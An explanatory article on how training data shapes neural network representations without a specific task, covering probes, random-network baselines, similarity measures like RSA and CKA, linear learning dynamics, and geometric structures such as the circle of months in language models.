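# How data shapes a neural network's internal representations when no task is set

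## What "without an objective" means, and how representations are measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. In a layer of 500 units, each representation is a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Neuroscientists also use the word "representation" for the pattern of activity across a population of neurons while an animal looks at a picture.

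Later layers receive only the representation, so its layout determines what they can do easily. If all dog pictures lie on one side of a plane and all cat pictures on the other, the next layer can separate them with a single weighted sum. Training with labels can produce such a layout because it rewards the network for telling dogs from cats. Orderly layouts also appear in networks that never received labels, which raises the question of how much of the order comes from the data and how much from the training signal.

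The usual training method is gradient descent. It needs a loss (or objective), a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training then repeats one small step many times, with a step size η:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

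Gradient descent changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss, since otherwise its gradient is zero. Everything a network learns from data this way therefore comes through some loss, so strictly speaking it never trains without an objective. People who say "without an objective" can mean four different things.

### Four situations with no task

Training "without an objective" most commonly means pretraining, which has a loss but no human labels or particular use, because the targets come from the data themselves. For example, a language model receives "The ship left the" and has to predict the next word in the text, "harbour". *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) gives the general recipe. An automatic process hides or alters part of a raw input, which leaves a modified input x, and keeps the missing part as a target z. With speech, the process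 can blank out a portion of a recording and use that portion as the target. The network consists of a representation function h and an output function k on top of it, and training minimises the sum of L(k(h(x)), z) over the data. Afterwards, engineers discard k and reuse h. Ericsson and colleagues point out that the choice of recipe affects which differences between inputs the representation keeps and which it drops.

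In animals, and in some models of them, weights can change by local rules with no global loss or reward. The standard example is Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens a connection when the cells at its two ends are active together. For a connection of strength w between an input cell with activity x and a receiving cell with activity y, the change is Δw = η x y, where η is the learning rate. If a mouse walks past a striped wall every day and never gets food for it, cells that fire together at the sight of the stripes can still strengthen their connections. Some such rules can be shown to increase a particular mathematical quantity, but no cell needs to receive that quantity as a signal. For example, Erkki Oja's stabilised version of Hebb's rule finds the direction in which the inputs vary most.

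A third possibility is that a loss drives training but some of the information in the input is irrelevant to it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested a simple case. A network read two strings made of the letters a and b and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. A letter c was inserted into a random half of the strings, somewhere after the first position and with no relation to the answer. The first letter is a target feature, meaning a property that the objective requires, while the presence of c is a non-target feature. After the network had trained on 20,000 pairs, a separate classifier could still detect the c from its representations well above chance. The classifier's accuracy fell when the network had fewer hidden units, so spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation. The same situation occurs on a larger scale in language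 models when engineers use loss masking, which leaves tokens in the input but removes their terms from the loss.

Finally, data may reach a network only in use, when its weights no longer change. For example, a user might paste a glossary of an invented language into a chat and ask for a translation. The model computes no loss or gradient, but the glossary still changes its representation of an invented word in the user's sentence, because each layer of a language model combines information from earlier words in the text. This change does not carry over to a new conversation without the glossary.

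These situations call for different explanations. A pretrained model may group words by meaning because predicting the next word requires it. A network's objective cannot have required it to retain the letter c, so if it does, the cause must be the architecture, the starting weights or side effects of training. Choosing between such explanations requires a way to tell what a representation contains.

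### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that an experimenter fits to a network's representations while the network itself stays frozen. For a property with several possible values, such as the part of speech of a word, a linear probe has the form

ẑ = softmax(A h + b)

where h is the representation, A and b are the only numbers to fit, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The experimenter fits A and b on some inputs whose property is known and measures accuracy on others. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that the result depends on the probe and on the probing data as well as on the network. An accuracy of 87.8, to use his example, is neither high nor low until one has something to compare it with.

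The main weakness of probing is that the probe itself learns, so its accuracy partly reflects its own training. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted probes for 45 part-of-speech tags to representations from ELMo, an early pretrained language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and fitted the probes again. ELMo could not have learned these random tags, so accuracy on them measures how well the probe memorises. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so almost all of its gain was in memorisation. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and using it instead of accuracy can change which representation ranks higher. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy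 than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some argue, as Belinkov recounts, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. This is right about information in the strict sense, but such information is hard to lose. As long as a layer never maps two different inputs to the same point, it preserves everything about the input, and a strong enough probe with enough data will find it. A linear probe is more useful for studying how a representation is laid out, because it detects only what a single weighted sum can extract. When a linear probe fails to find a property, the consensus, as *Excess Separability* (2026) puts it, is that this shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

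### Why an untrained network is a necessary baseline

Before training, a network's weights are random. A wide layer with random weights applies the same transformation to every input and seldom maps different inputs to nearly the same output, so much of what was readable in the input stays readable. A probe that succeeds on a trained network may therefore have found something that neither the training data nor the objective produced.

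*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied linear probes to a network that builds molecules step by step and trains on a reward for good ones. Using the network's representations of 32,054 molecules, the probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for the same architecture with random weights. On molecular size and weight, the random network did slightly better than the trained one. Yet only the trained network produces high-reward molecules that a chemist could make, so training had changed something that these probes could not detect.

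*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a dead fish that seemed to respond to photographs in a brain scanner, turns the comparison into a statistical test. One fits the same probe to many copies of the network with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (number of copies + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099. On BERT, a widely used language model, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat random guessing at every layer, but did not differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it lies in the identity of the words, which random layers preserve. Training's contribution is the margin by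 which probes on the trained model outperform those on the random copies.

How much of a model to randomise depends on the question. The same study tested whether the representations of place names in Pythia-160m, a small model, contain latitude and longitude. It randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors assigned to words before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. The figure fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random baseline at first and clearly better towards the end of the network. Because this baseline includes whatever pretraining had already put into the embeddings, it isolates what the later layers contribute.

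Comparing a trained network with a random one helps show which properties depend on training. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) examined a network that works on the digits of integers. Remainders after division by 8 formed separate clusters even in a random encoder, but the leading digit of T(n), a number computed from the input n, separated only after training. The study also fitted classifiers to the raw digits, since a property that is easy to read from the input needs no network. Random networks can also score well on measures other than probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), an automatic score for how well a language model's internal features can be explained was about the same for trained and randomised models.

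### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can detect a property more accurately in a trained network than in an untrained one even if the trained network doesn't use that property. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense, a task on which guessing scores 50%. In one of their architectures, the probe scored 82.8% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the other.

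Most of the tense information came from the word vectors both networks started with, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text with a self-supervised objective. Training on a task that did not need this information left it in place. When the experimenters started from random word vectors instead, the scores dropped to 63.1% and 63.8%. It is harder to tell where the remaining 13 points above chance came from, and an untrained encoder might retain some of that information too.

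Belinkov attributes the difficulty to the experimental set-up, in which the experimenter trains the probe after the network and scores it without reference to the network's own output. Showing that the network uses a property requires an intervention, such as removing the property from the representation and checking whether the output changes. This test can still miss a property that the network uses, because networks often contain several routes to the same answer, and one route can compensate for the loss of another and leave the output unchanged.

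### Effective dimension

Probes examine one property at a time, while other measures describe the layout of a representation as a whole. Four pictures can illustrate how these measures behave: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Network A has two units. Its colour unit gives +3 for red and −3 for blue, and its shape unit gives +1 for circles and −1 for squares.

Effective dimension measures how many directions a set of representations spreads over. One computes the covariance matrix of the units and takes its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are the variances along the main directions of spread. The participation ratio then combines them:

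effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Network A has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so its effective dimension is 10² / (81 + 1) = 100/82, or about 1.22. It uses two units, but nearly all the spread lies along colour. A network with eigenvalues 3 and 3 has equal spread in both directions, so its effective dimension is 6² / (9 + 9) = 2.

The same example shows the weakness of this measure, because shape contributes little to the figure of 1.22 even though a linear probe can decode shape from network A without error. Variance also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) reports eigenvalues from about 0.015 to 36.6 in a small network trained on handwritten digits. One can rescale such a layer until all eigenvalues equal 1, which is called whitening, and undo the rescaling in the next layer's weights.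 The output stays the same, but the participation ratio rises to the full number of dimensions. The number of inputs also limits the participation ratio, since n inputs can spread over at most n − 1 directions around their mean.

### Comparing two representations with RSA and CKA

Two networks have no units in common, and a brain has no units in common with either, so one cannot subtract one representation from another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing distances. For each system one fills a table D with the dissimilarity between the patterns for every pair of inputs, and then compares the two tables:

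RSA = correlation(D for system 1, D for system 2)

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* uses 96 pictures to make a 96 by 96 table, where each entry is 1 minus the correlation between the response patterns to two pictures. The same kind of table can be made for a brain region and a computer model. The two can then be compared without working out which neuron corresponds to which unit, an advantage described in *Representational geometry*, an overview for neuroscientists. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) instead defines dissimilarity as squared distance and compares the tables by the cosine of the angle between them.

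RSA's main weakness is that the features with the largest variance dominate the distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) applies RSA to many pairs of small networks and concludes that RSA can mislead when some features drive a representation more than others. Noise unrelated to the task also lowers the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works from the same idea with dot products in place of distances. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per unit of the first network, and Y the same for the second, with the same inputs in the same order. The networks may have different numbers of units. First subtract from each column its mean, which is the centring. Then

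CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

where the prime swaps rows and columns and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks and showed that it could match up corresponding layers of networks that had started from different random weights, where earlier measures failed.

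CKA also depends on variance, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks with the same essential features are not guaranteed a high raw score. The usual estimator also overestimates CKA when there are few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version in which a value near zero indicates no more agreement than chance.

### Why the score depends on the metric and the inputs

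Now add a network B, which differs from A only in emphasis: its colour unit gives ±1 and its shape unit ±3. Both networks encode colour and shape and nothing else, and a linear probe reads both properties perfectly from either. The measures give these values:

| Measure, applied to networks A and B | Score |
|---|---|
| RSA, correlation of squared distances | −0.32 |
| RSA, cosine of squared distances | 0.65 |
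| Linear CKA | 0.22 |
| Canonical correlation | 1.00 |

Canonical correlation, in the last row, is unaffected by any reversible linear change of coordinates, even one that stretches some directions more than others. CKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, but unequal stretching changes its value. Researchers have disagreed about which measure is right. Cain holds that representations are defined only up to a reversible linear change, because the next layer can always undo it. He inserted such a change into trained networks and adjusted the classifier to compensate. All predictions stayed the same, but for the handwritten digits the cosine similarity between two representations shifted by 0.13 on average, and the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of only 0.72.

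Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons to keep scale in the comparison. First, networks that start from different random weights develop similar large directions of variance, and gradient descent learns fastest along those directions, so scale affects later training. Second, once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, a reversible linear map can generally turn any arrangement of the points into any other, so a measure that ignores all such maps gives every pair of networks the same score. Ignoring scale seems defensible for studying what the next layer could extract, but a study of what a network will learn easily, or which inputs it places close together, has to keep it.

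Two networks can also get a high score without computing the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal (2026)* shows that, in linear networks, RSA reliably tracks what a network computes only when additional constraints leave just one possible table of similarities.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of formula. Suppose the test pictures for networks A and B were all circles, in many shades from red to blue, and both colour units responded in proportion to the shade. The shape units would give the same value for every picture, so centring would reduce them to zero, and CKA would rise from 0.22 to 1. The effect is milder in real models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image collections and tested whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one collection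 were also relatively similar on another. The correlation between collections averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Rankings of model pairs therefore carry over fairly well, but a similarity score from a single set of images describes the two models only on those images.

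## How the statistics of data become geometry inside a model

Take the red circle, the red square, the blue circle and the blue square again, this time as training data. Each picture consists of two numbers, +3 or −3 for its colour and +1 or −1 for its shape. If the four pictures are equally common, colour and shape are independent, with variances of 9 and 1. A very small network receives these pairs of numbers. It has one hidden unit and no non-linear function, so its whole representation of a picture is a single number:

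h = w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape

The output layer can only multiply the single number h by fixed weights, so it cannot recover both colour and shape from it. The objective therefore determines which of the two h represents.

Suppose the objective is reconstruction, so the output should match the input. If h carries colour, the output gets the colour right, but the best it can output for the shape is 0. The average squared error is then the variance of shape, which is 1. If h carries shape instead, the error is the variance of colour, which is 9. Mixtures give errors in between. If the network encodes and decodes with the same weight vector, of length 1 and at an angle φ to the colour axis, the error is 9 − 8 cos²φ. This is lowest at φ = 0, so reconstruction keeps colour.

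Suppose the objective is to predict a label that is +1 for circles and −1 for squares. The error is 0 if h carries only shape. If h carries only colour, the best output is always 0, and the error is 1. A unit that mixes the two with equal weights has an error of 0.9, because most of its variance comes from colour. Training therefore drives w₁ to zero.

Both networks trained on the same four pictures, but the one trained to reconstruct them maps the red circle and the red square to the same point, while the one trained on labels maps the red circle and the blue circle to the same point. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0, and the RSA correlation is −0.5. The representations differ this much because the labels depend on shape, the feature that varies least. If the labels had depended on colour, both networks would have kept colour, and comparing their representations would have shown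 no effect of the objective.

### Principal components and singular directions

The direction in which data vary most is their first principal component, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it. Oja's version of Hebb's rule finds the first principal component. It adds a term that stops the connections from growing without limit:

Δw = η y (x − y w)

Each connection needs only its own input x, the activity y of the receiving cell and its own strength w. Averaged over the four pictures, the rule gives

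Δw₁ = η w₁ (9 − v)

Δw₂ = η w₂ (1 − v)

where v = 9w₁² + w₂² is the variance of the cell's activity. If the weights start at 0.6 for colour and 0.8 for shape, v is 3.88, so the colour weight grows and the shape weight shrinks. The changes stop when the weights reach 1 and 0. The cell ends up with the same representation as the reconstruction network, although nothing in it ever compared an output with a target.

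A linear autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer, using no non-linear functions. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that, with k hidden units, the best solution preserves the first k principal components of the data. Individual hidden units need not correspond to individual components, because the output layer can undo any reversible mixing of the components.

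For labels and other targets, the correlation between inputs and targets takes over the role of variance. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how linear networks with a hidden layer learn it. One computes the average product of every target with every input feature and arranges these averages in a table Σ. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into a sum:

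Σ = s₁u₁v₁′ + s₂u₂v₂′ + …

Each term is a mode that links a pattern v across the inputs to a pattern u across the targets, and the singular value s is the strength of the link. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, gradient descent with N hidden units converges to the N strongest modes. The gradient is also zero at other sets of N modes, but these are unstable, and a small perturbation is enough to move training towards the strongest set.

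In the label task above, the average product of label and colour is 0 and that of label and shape is 1, so shape is the only mode. In reconstruction, the targets are the inputs, so the table holds the variances 9 and 1, and its modes are the principal components. In a linear network, switching from reconstruction to labels only changes this table. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), when the initial weights are small, learning depends only on the table of average input-target products and the matching table for the inputs.

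The singular values also set the speed of learning. When the initial weights are small, the time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is its singular value. The mode's strength stays near zero at first, then rises quickly and levels off. Saxe and colleagues simulated this with 32 items, each described by 1,000 features generated from a branching tree, so that neighbouring items shared most of their features. The formula approximated the learning curves of linear networks well. It also worked for a non-linear network, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), a later paper by Saxe and others used the theory to model how children's categories become progressively finer.

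Variance and usefulness conflict in photographs, as they do in the coloured shapes. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024), a deep autoencoder learned the directions of greatest variance first. The features most useful for recognising objects lay in directions of low variance, and the network learned them last. Its recognition performance therefore kept improving long after its reconstructions had started to look good.

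Linear theory is strictly limited because its tables contain only averages over pairs of quantities. Suppose the label is +1 for red circles and blue squares, and −1 for blue circles and red squares. The label then has zero correlation with either colour or shape. A linear network learns nothing from this label, however many hidden units it has, but a small non-linear network can solve the task.

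### Spare hidden units and large initial weights

With two hidden units, the reconstruction network can represent both features, and its error falls to zero. From equally small initial weights, it learns colour in a ninth of the time it needs for shape. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) gives the final strength of a mode as its singular value divided by the variance of its input. This is 9/9 for colour and 1/1 for shape, so the network eventually reproduces both at full strength.

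The label network still needs only one direction, so the initial weights determine what happens to the second. Gradient descent in small steps conserves certain quantities in a linear network. For each hidden unit, one of them is the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If all weights start near zero, this difference stays near zero, so a unit can respond strongly to its inputs only if it also strongly affects the output. Any colour in such a unit would make the prediction worse. A similar conserved quantity for each pair of units prevents two units from both carrying colour and cancelling each other at the output. Colour therefore stays close to zero in the hidden layer.

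Large initial weights change the result. In one example, the first unit starts with a weight of 1 from colour and no connection to the output, and the second starts with a weight of 0.5 from shape and 0.5 to the output. The colour unit has no influence on the error, so its incoming weight has a gradient of zero. Its outgoing weight does not change either, because colour has no correlation with the remaining error. Training only raises the shape unit's two weights to 1. The finished network has a colour unit at ±3 and a shape unit at ±1, so colour dominates its representation even though predicting the labels does not require it. This network is identical to network A, with an effective dimension of 1.22.

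If the colour weight starts at 0.01 instead, the colour unit ends at ±0.03 and the effective dimension is about 1.00. Without noise, a linear probe decodes colour perfectly in both cases, so its accuracy would not reveal the 10,000-fold difference in variance. Deep non-linear networks can also weaken features that their labels do not require, but the starting weights only partly explain this. With a single hidden unit, the starting weights would not have mattered, because the unit must affect the output to predict the label, so reducing the error would remove colour from it.

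### How predicting the next word groups contexts

A language model has far more than two features and one label, but its objective also works through correlations between inputs and targets. The last layer turns the text so far, the context, into a representation h. Every token v in the vocabulary has an output vector e_v, and the model gives v a probability proportional to exp(e_v · h). When the next token in the training text arrives, the gradient pushes h in the direction

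e_next − Σ p(v) e_v

where p(v) is the probability that the model had given to v. The push is towards the vector of the token that came next and away from the average of the vectors that the model expected. Contexts that tend to have the same continuations receive similar pushes and move closer together, even if they share no words.

This grouping does not always follow meaning. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a sentence in which a chief executive calls a merger done with one in which a surgeon calls an operation done. Just before the last word, both are likely to continue with a word such as "done", "complete" or "successful", so their representations may be close although the sentences describe different events. To test whether late layers lose the wider meaning, the researchers cut long documents in two and tried to match each beginning to its ending.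 Averaging a layer's ordinary representations worked well only in the earliest layers, while averaging its value vectors, through which tokens pass information to later tokens, worked better with depth. The wider content was therefore still available in the model, but the geometry of the late representations reflected the next word more than the document.

We can work out where this grouping leads by assuming that each context's representation can take any value, which ignores the limits of a real architecture. In any finite collection of text, most tokens never follow a given context. To push their probability towards zero, the model has to keep widening the gap between their logits and those of the tokens that do follow it. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves that contexts with the same set of possible next tokens then converge on the same direction as the penalty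 on large weights goes to zero. The exact probabilities are encoded in a part of the representation that stays finite while the rest grows. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects this to singular directions. A table of which tokens follow which contexts has modes, as Σ does, and the modes that determine the word and context vectors also correspond to concepts.

Overlapping continuations make such a geometry informative. In classification with one correct label per example, well-trained networks tend towards neural collapse, where all examples of a class gather at one point and the classes lie equally far apart, so a cat is no closer to a dog than to a lorry. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examined next-token prediction in the artificial case where every context has just one continuation, so overlap cannot make contexts similar. Semantic geometry still appeared,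 but only temporarily during training.

Next-token prediction also gives words a geometry, because words that occur in similar contexts need similar output vectors. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) proved that the distance between two word vectors tracks the Hellinger distance between the distributions of their contexts, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the words share no contexts. The possible error in this distance is √(ε/p), where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer word. For ε = 0.01 and a word that makes up 1% of the text, the error term is 1, which covers the whole scale, and most words are much rarer than that. The theorem is therefore informative only when prediction is extremely accurate or the words are very common. The relation can still hold in cases where the theorem doesn't guarantee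 it. In a small simulation with 16 groups of words, Wang found a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two distances, although the model was trained only on next-token prediction and never received the groups.

### From four seasons to a square

Language models place the months of the year on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words occur near each other. For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they occur together within a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. The association between them is

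M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The association of two words is zero if they occur together only as often as chance predicts. If they occur together three times as often as that, it is 2 × (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1. Early word embedding methods such as word2vec give each word a fixed vector, chosen so that the dot product of two words' vectors approximately equals their association.

Four seasons are enough to show how a circle can come out of this. Suppose that the association between two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In arbitrary units, it is 4 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbours and 1 for opposites:

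| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Vectors with these dot products follow from the table's eigenvectors, the patterns of four numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. The scaling factors are the eigenvalues. They are easy to check by hand:

- The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9.
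- The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) has eigenvalue 4 − 1 = 3.
- The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 3.
- The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 4 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

To get the coordinates of the seasons, one scales each pattern to length 1 and multiplies it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The pattern with eigenvalue 9 gives every season the same coordinate, 1.5, so subtracting the mean removes it. The two patterns with eigenvalue 3 put spring at (1.22, 0), summer at (0, 1.22), autumn at (−1.22, 0) and winter at (0, −1.22), which are the corners of a square. The last pattern raises spring and autumn by 0.5 and lowers summer and winter by 0.5, so in three dimensions the square bends into a saddle. With all four coordinates included, the dot products match the matrix entries. For spring and summer, 1.5² + 0 − 0.5² = 2, and for spring and autumn, 1.5² − 1.22² + 0.5² = 1.

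The two equal eigenvalues follow from the symmetry of the table. Moving every season one place forward leaves the table unchanged, so shifting an eigenvector's entries one place forward must give another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, −1), and together they give a figure with equal width and height. If the symmetry is only approximate, the figure distorts gradually as the symmetry weakens. With an association of 0.5 between spring and autumn and 1.5 between summer and winter, the eigenvalues become 3.5 and 2.5, and the half-diagonals of the square change to 1.32 and 1.12.

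### Months, years and places in real text

With twelve months, the patterns become sampled sine and cosine waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of words evenly spaced on a cycle whose association depends only on distance, provided the vectors have enough dimensions. The wave that completes one cycle per year gives the circle, and the wave that completes two gives the saddle. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. The theory then predicts that a wave with n cycles has an amplitude proportional to

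√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how far association reaches, on a scale where the year has length 2. If σ is 1, or half a year, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first. Slow waves always have the largest amplitudes for this kind of association, which is why a plot of the two main directions shows a plain circle.

Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, with ripples from the faster waves. Places spread over two dimensions. In both cases, the slow waves let a linear probe recover the year or the coordinates from a modest number of components. According to the theory, doubling the number of components halves the bound on the squared error for years, while halving it for places takes four times as many components. This fits the earlier result that the word embeddings of Pythia-160m already contain geographical information.

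Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on word embeddings from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia and on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. In both, months formed the predicted circle and years formed the predicted curve. For 48 US states, the main directions varied slowly across the map, as predicted. The curve for years departs from the theory with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others. The theory matches the shape and relative size of the waves but usually gets their absolute size wrong. One reason is that the simple form of the proof assumes a table with no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive.

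### Why the circle survives without the month pairs

To test whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months together, Karkada and colleagues simulated removing those sentences. They set the association between every pair of months to zero in the Wikipedia table, then computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted associations.

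Their explanation is that the time of year is a latent variable, a hidden factor that affects many words at once. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Let each word i have a favourite time of year t_i, and let its frequency rise around that time. If words depend on each other only through the season, then averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

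where K depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. The symmetry that the circle needs thus extends from the twelve months to every seasonal word.

Other words can restore the information lost when all associations among the four seasons are set to zero. Suppose each season has one helper word, such as "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski", and the helpers have the original associations of 4, 2 and 1 with the seasons and with each other. No vectors can reproduce this table exactly, because a season with zero association with itself would need a vector of length zero, which would also have zero association with its helper. The vectors that fit best still put the seasons on a square, 0.82 from the centre instead of 1.22. With ten helpers for each season, the distance is 1.13, close to the original. The deleted entries matter less as more words share the hidden factor. In the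 Wikipedia table, the associations among the months are only 144 of 625 million entries.

Karkada and colleagues checked that the helper words had to be seasonal. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This means that a model can arrange items correctly without data that compare them directly, which makes it hard to remove a structure from a model by filtering out the most obvious sentences. However, the researchers only altered a table for word embeddings and did not retrain a large language model on text with those sentences removed.

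### Other symmetries

Shifting the seasons around their cycle leaves the associations in their table unchanged. Other groups of words can be rearranged in other ways without changing their associations, and all the rearrangements that do this for a given table form what mathematicians call a group. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to a wide range of these mathematical groups. It proves that the patterns come in sets, and that a rearrangement turns each pattern into a combination of patterns from the same set. For example, a shift of the seasons turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, −1). The group determines which sets are possible, but how large the patterns in each set are depends on the text.

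They tested this on chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians can shift a chord up or down by a fixed number of semitones, or mirror it, which turns major chords into minor ones. If the association between two chords depended only on relations that these moves preserve, 19 numbers would describe the whole table of associations among the 24 major and minor chords. Those numbers accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings came close. Under that assumption, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. The predicted and actual chord positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The chords are ordered around the circles by the circle of fifths, which music students learn as a basic map of harmony.

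Stars and constellations have the symmetry of a sphere if their association depends only on the angle between them in the sky. Earlier work had found that language models represent 188 such objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted further patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of faster waves on a circle. They found these patterns in the expected order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the basic sphere matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

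The evidence that text statistics produce the sphere is weaker. Storan and colleagues could not inspect the statistics of Mistral's training data, so they tested the symmetry on the model's own representations. They found that similarity there depends on angle, but this dependence largely guarantees the harmonics mathematically, whatever caused it. For independent evidence they used astronomy books, where the cosine was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they had picked these four books from 24 because word associations in them already correlated with positions in the sky. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times as large had no such correlation, since most words for constellations also have other uses. Simulations suggested that the books would match the model with 32 to 64 times as much text of the right kind.

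### What pairwise statistics leave unexplained in deep models

Karkada and colleagues conclude that principles independent of task and architecture largely govern these geometries. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because every model in it learned from text with an objective that rewards capturing which words go together. No model was trained on the same text with an unrelated objective. As the coloured shapes show, an objective can discard the direction with the most variance, so agreement among text predictors cannot establish that the data alone determine the geometry.

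Some structure also comes from how text is split into tokens. Gemma 2 2B reads years digit by digit, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. Among its representations of US states, the largest direction of variation separates two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names. Karkada and colleagues left this direction out of their comparison. Their account also did not explain hierarchies, such as animals divided into birds and mammals, but Nava and Wyart have since derived a coarse-to-fine organisation from co-occurrence too.

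The largest gap is that a fixed table of associations cannot describe how context changes a word's representation, because the table is the same for every sentence. A word embedding has a single vector for "May", which mixes the month with the verb and lies off the circle. In Gemma, the word on its own stays off the circle at every layer, but in the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moves towards its proper place over successive layers.

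In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how much of a model's behaviour averages can capture. Each layer of the model uses attention to combine information from earlier tokens, with several attention heads doing this in parallel. The researchers recorded how strongly each head attends, on average, from one kind of token to another. They then predicted each token's average representation at every layer using only these averages, the input embeddings and the model's fixed weights. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between prediction and measurement was above 0.9 in the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last layer. Replacing the measured attention with co-occurrence counts made the predictions worse, but less so than the other substitutes they tried. Word statistics thus account for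 much of the average geometry, but the trained weights add structure that the counts lack, and this structure differs from layer to layer.

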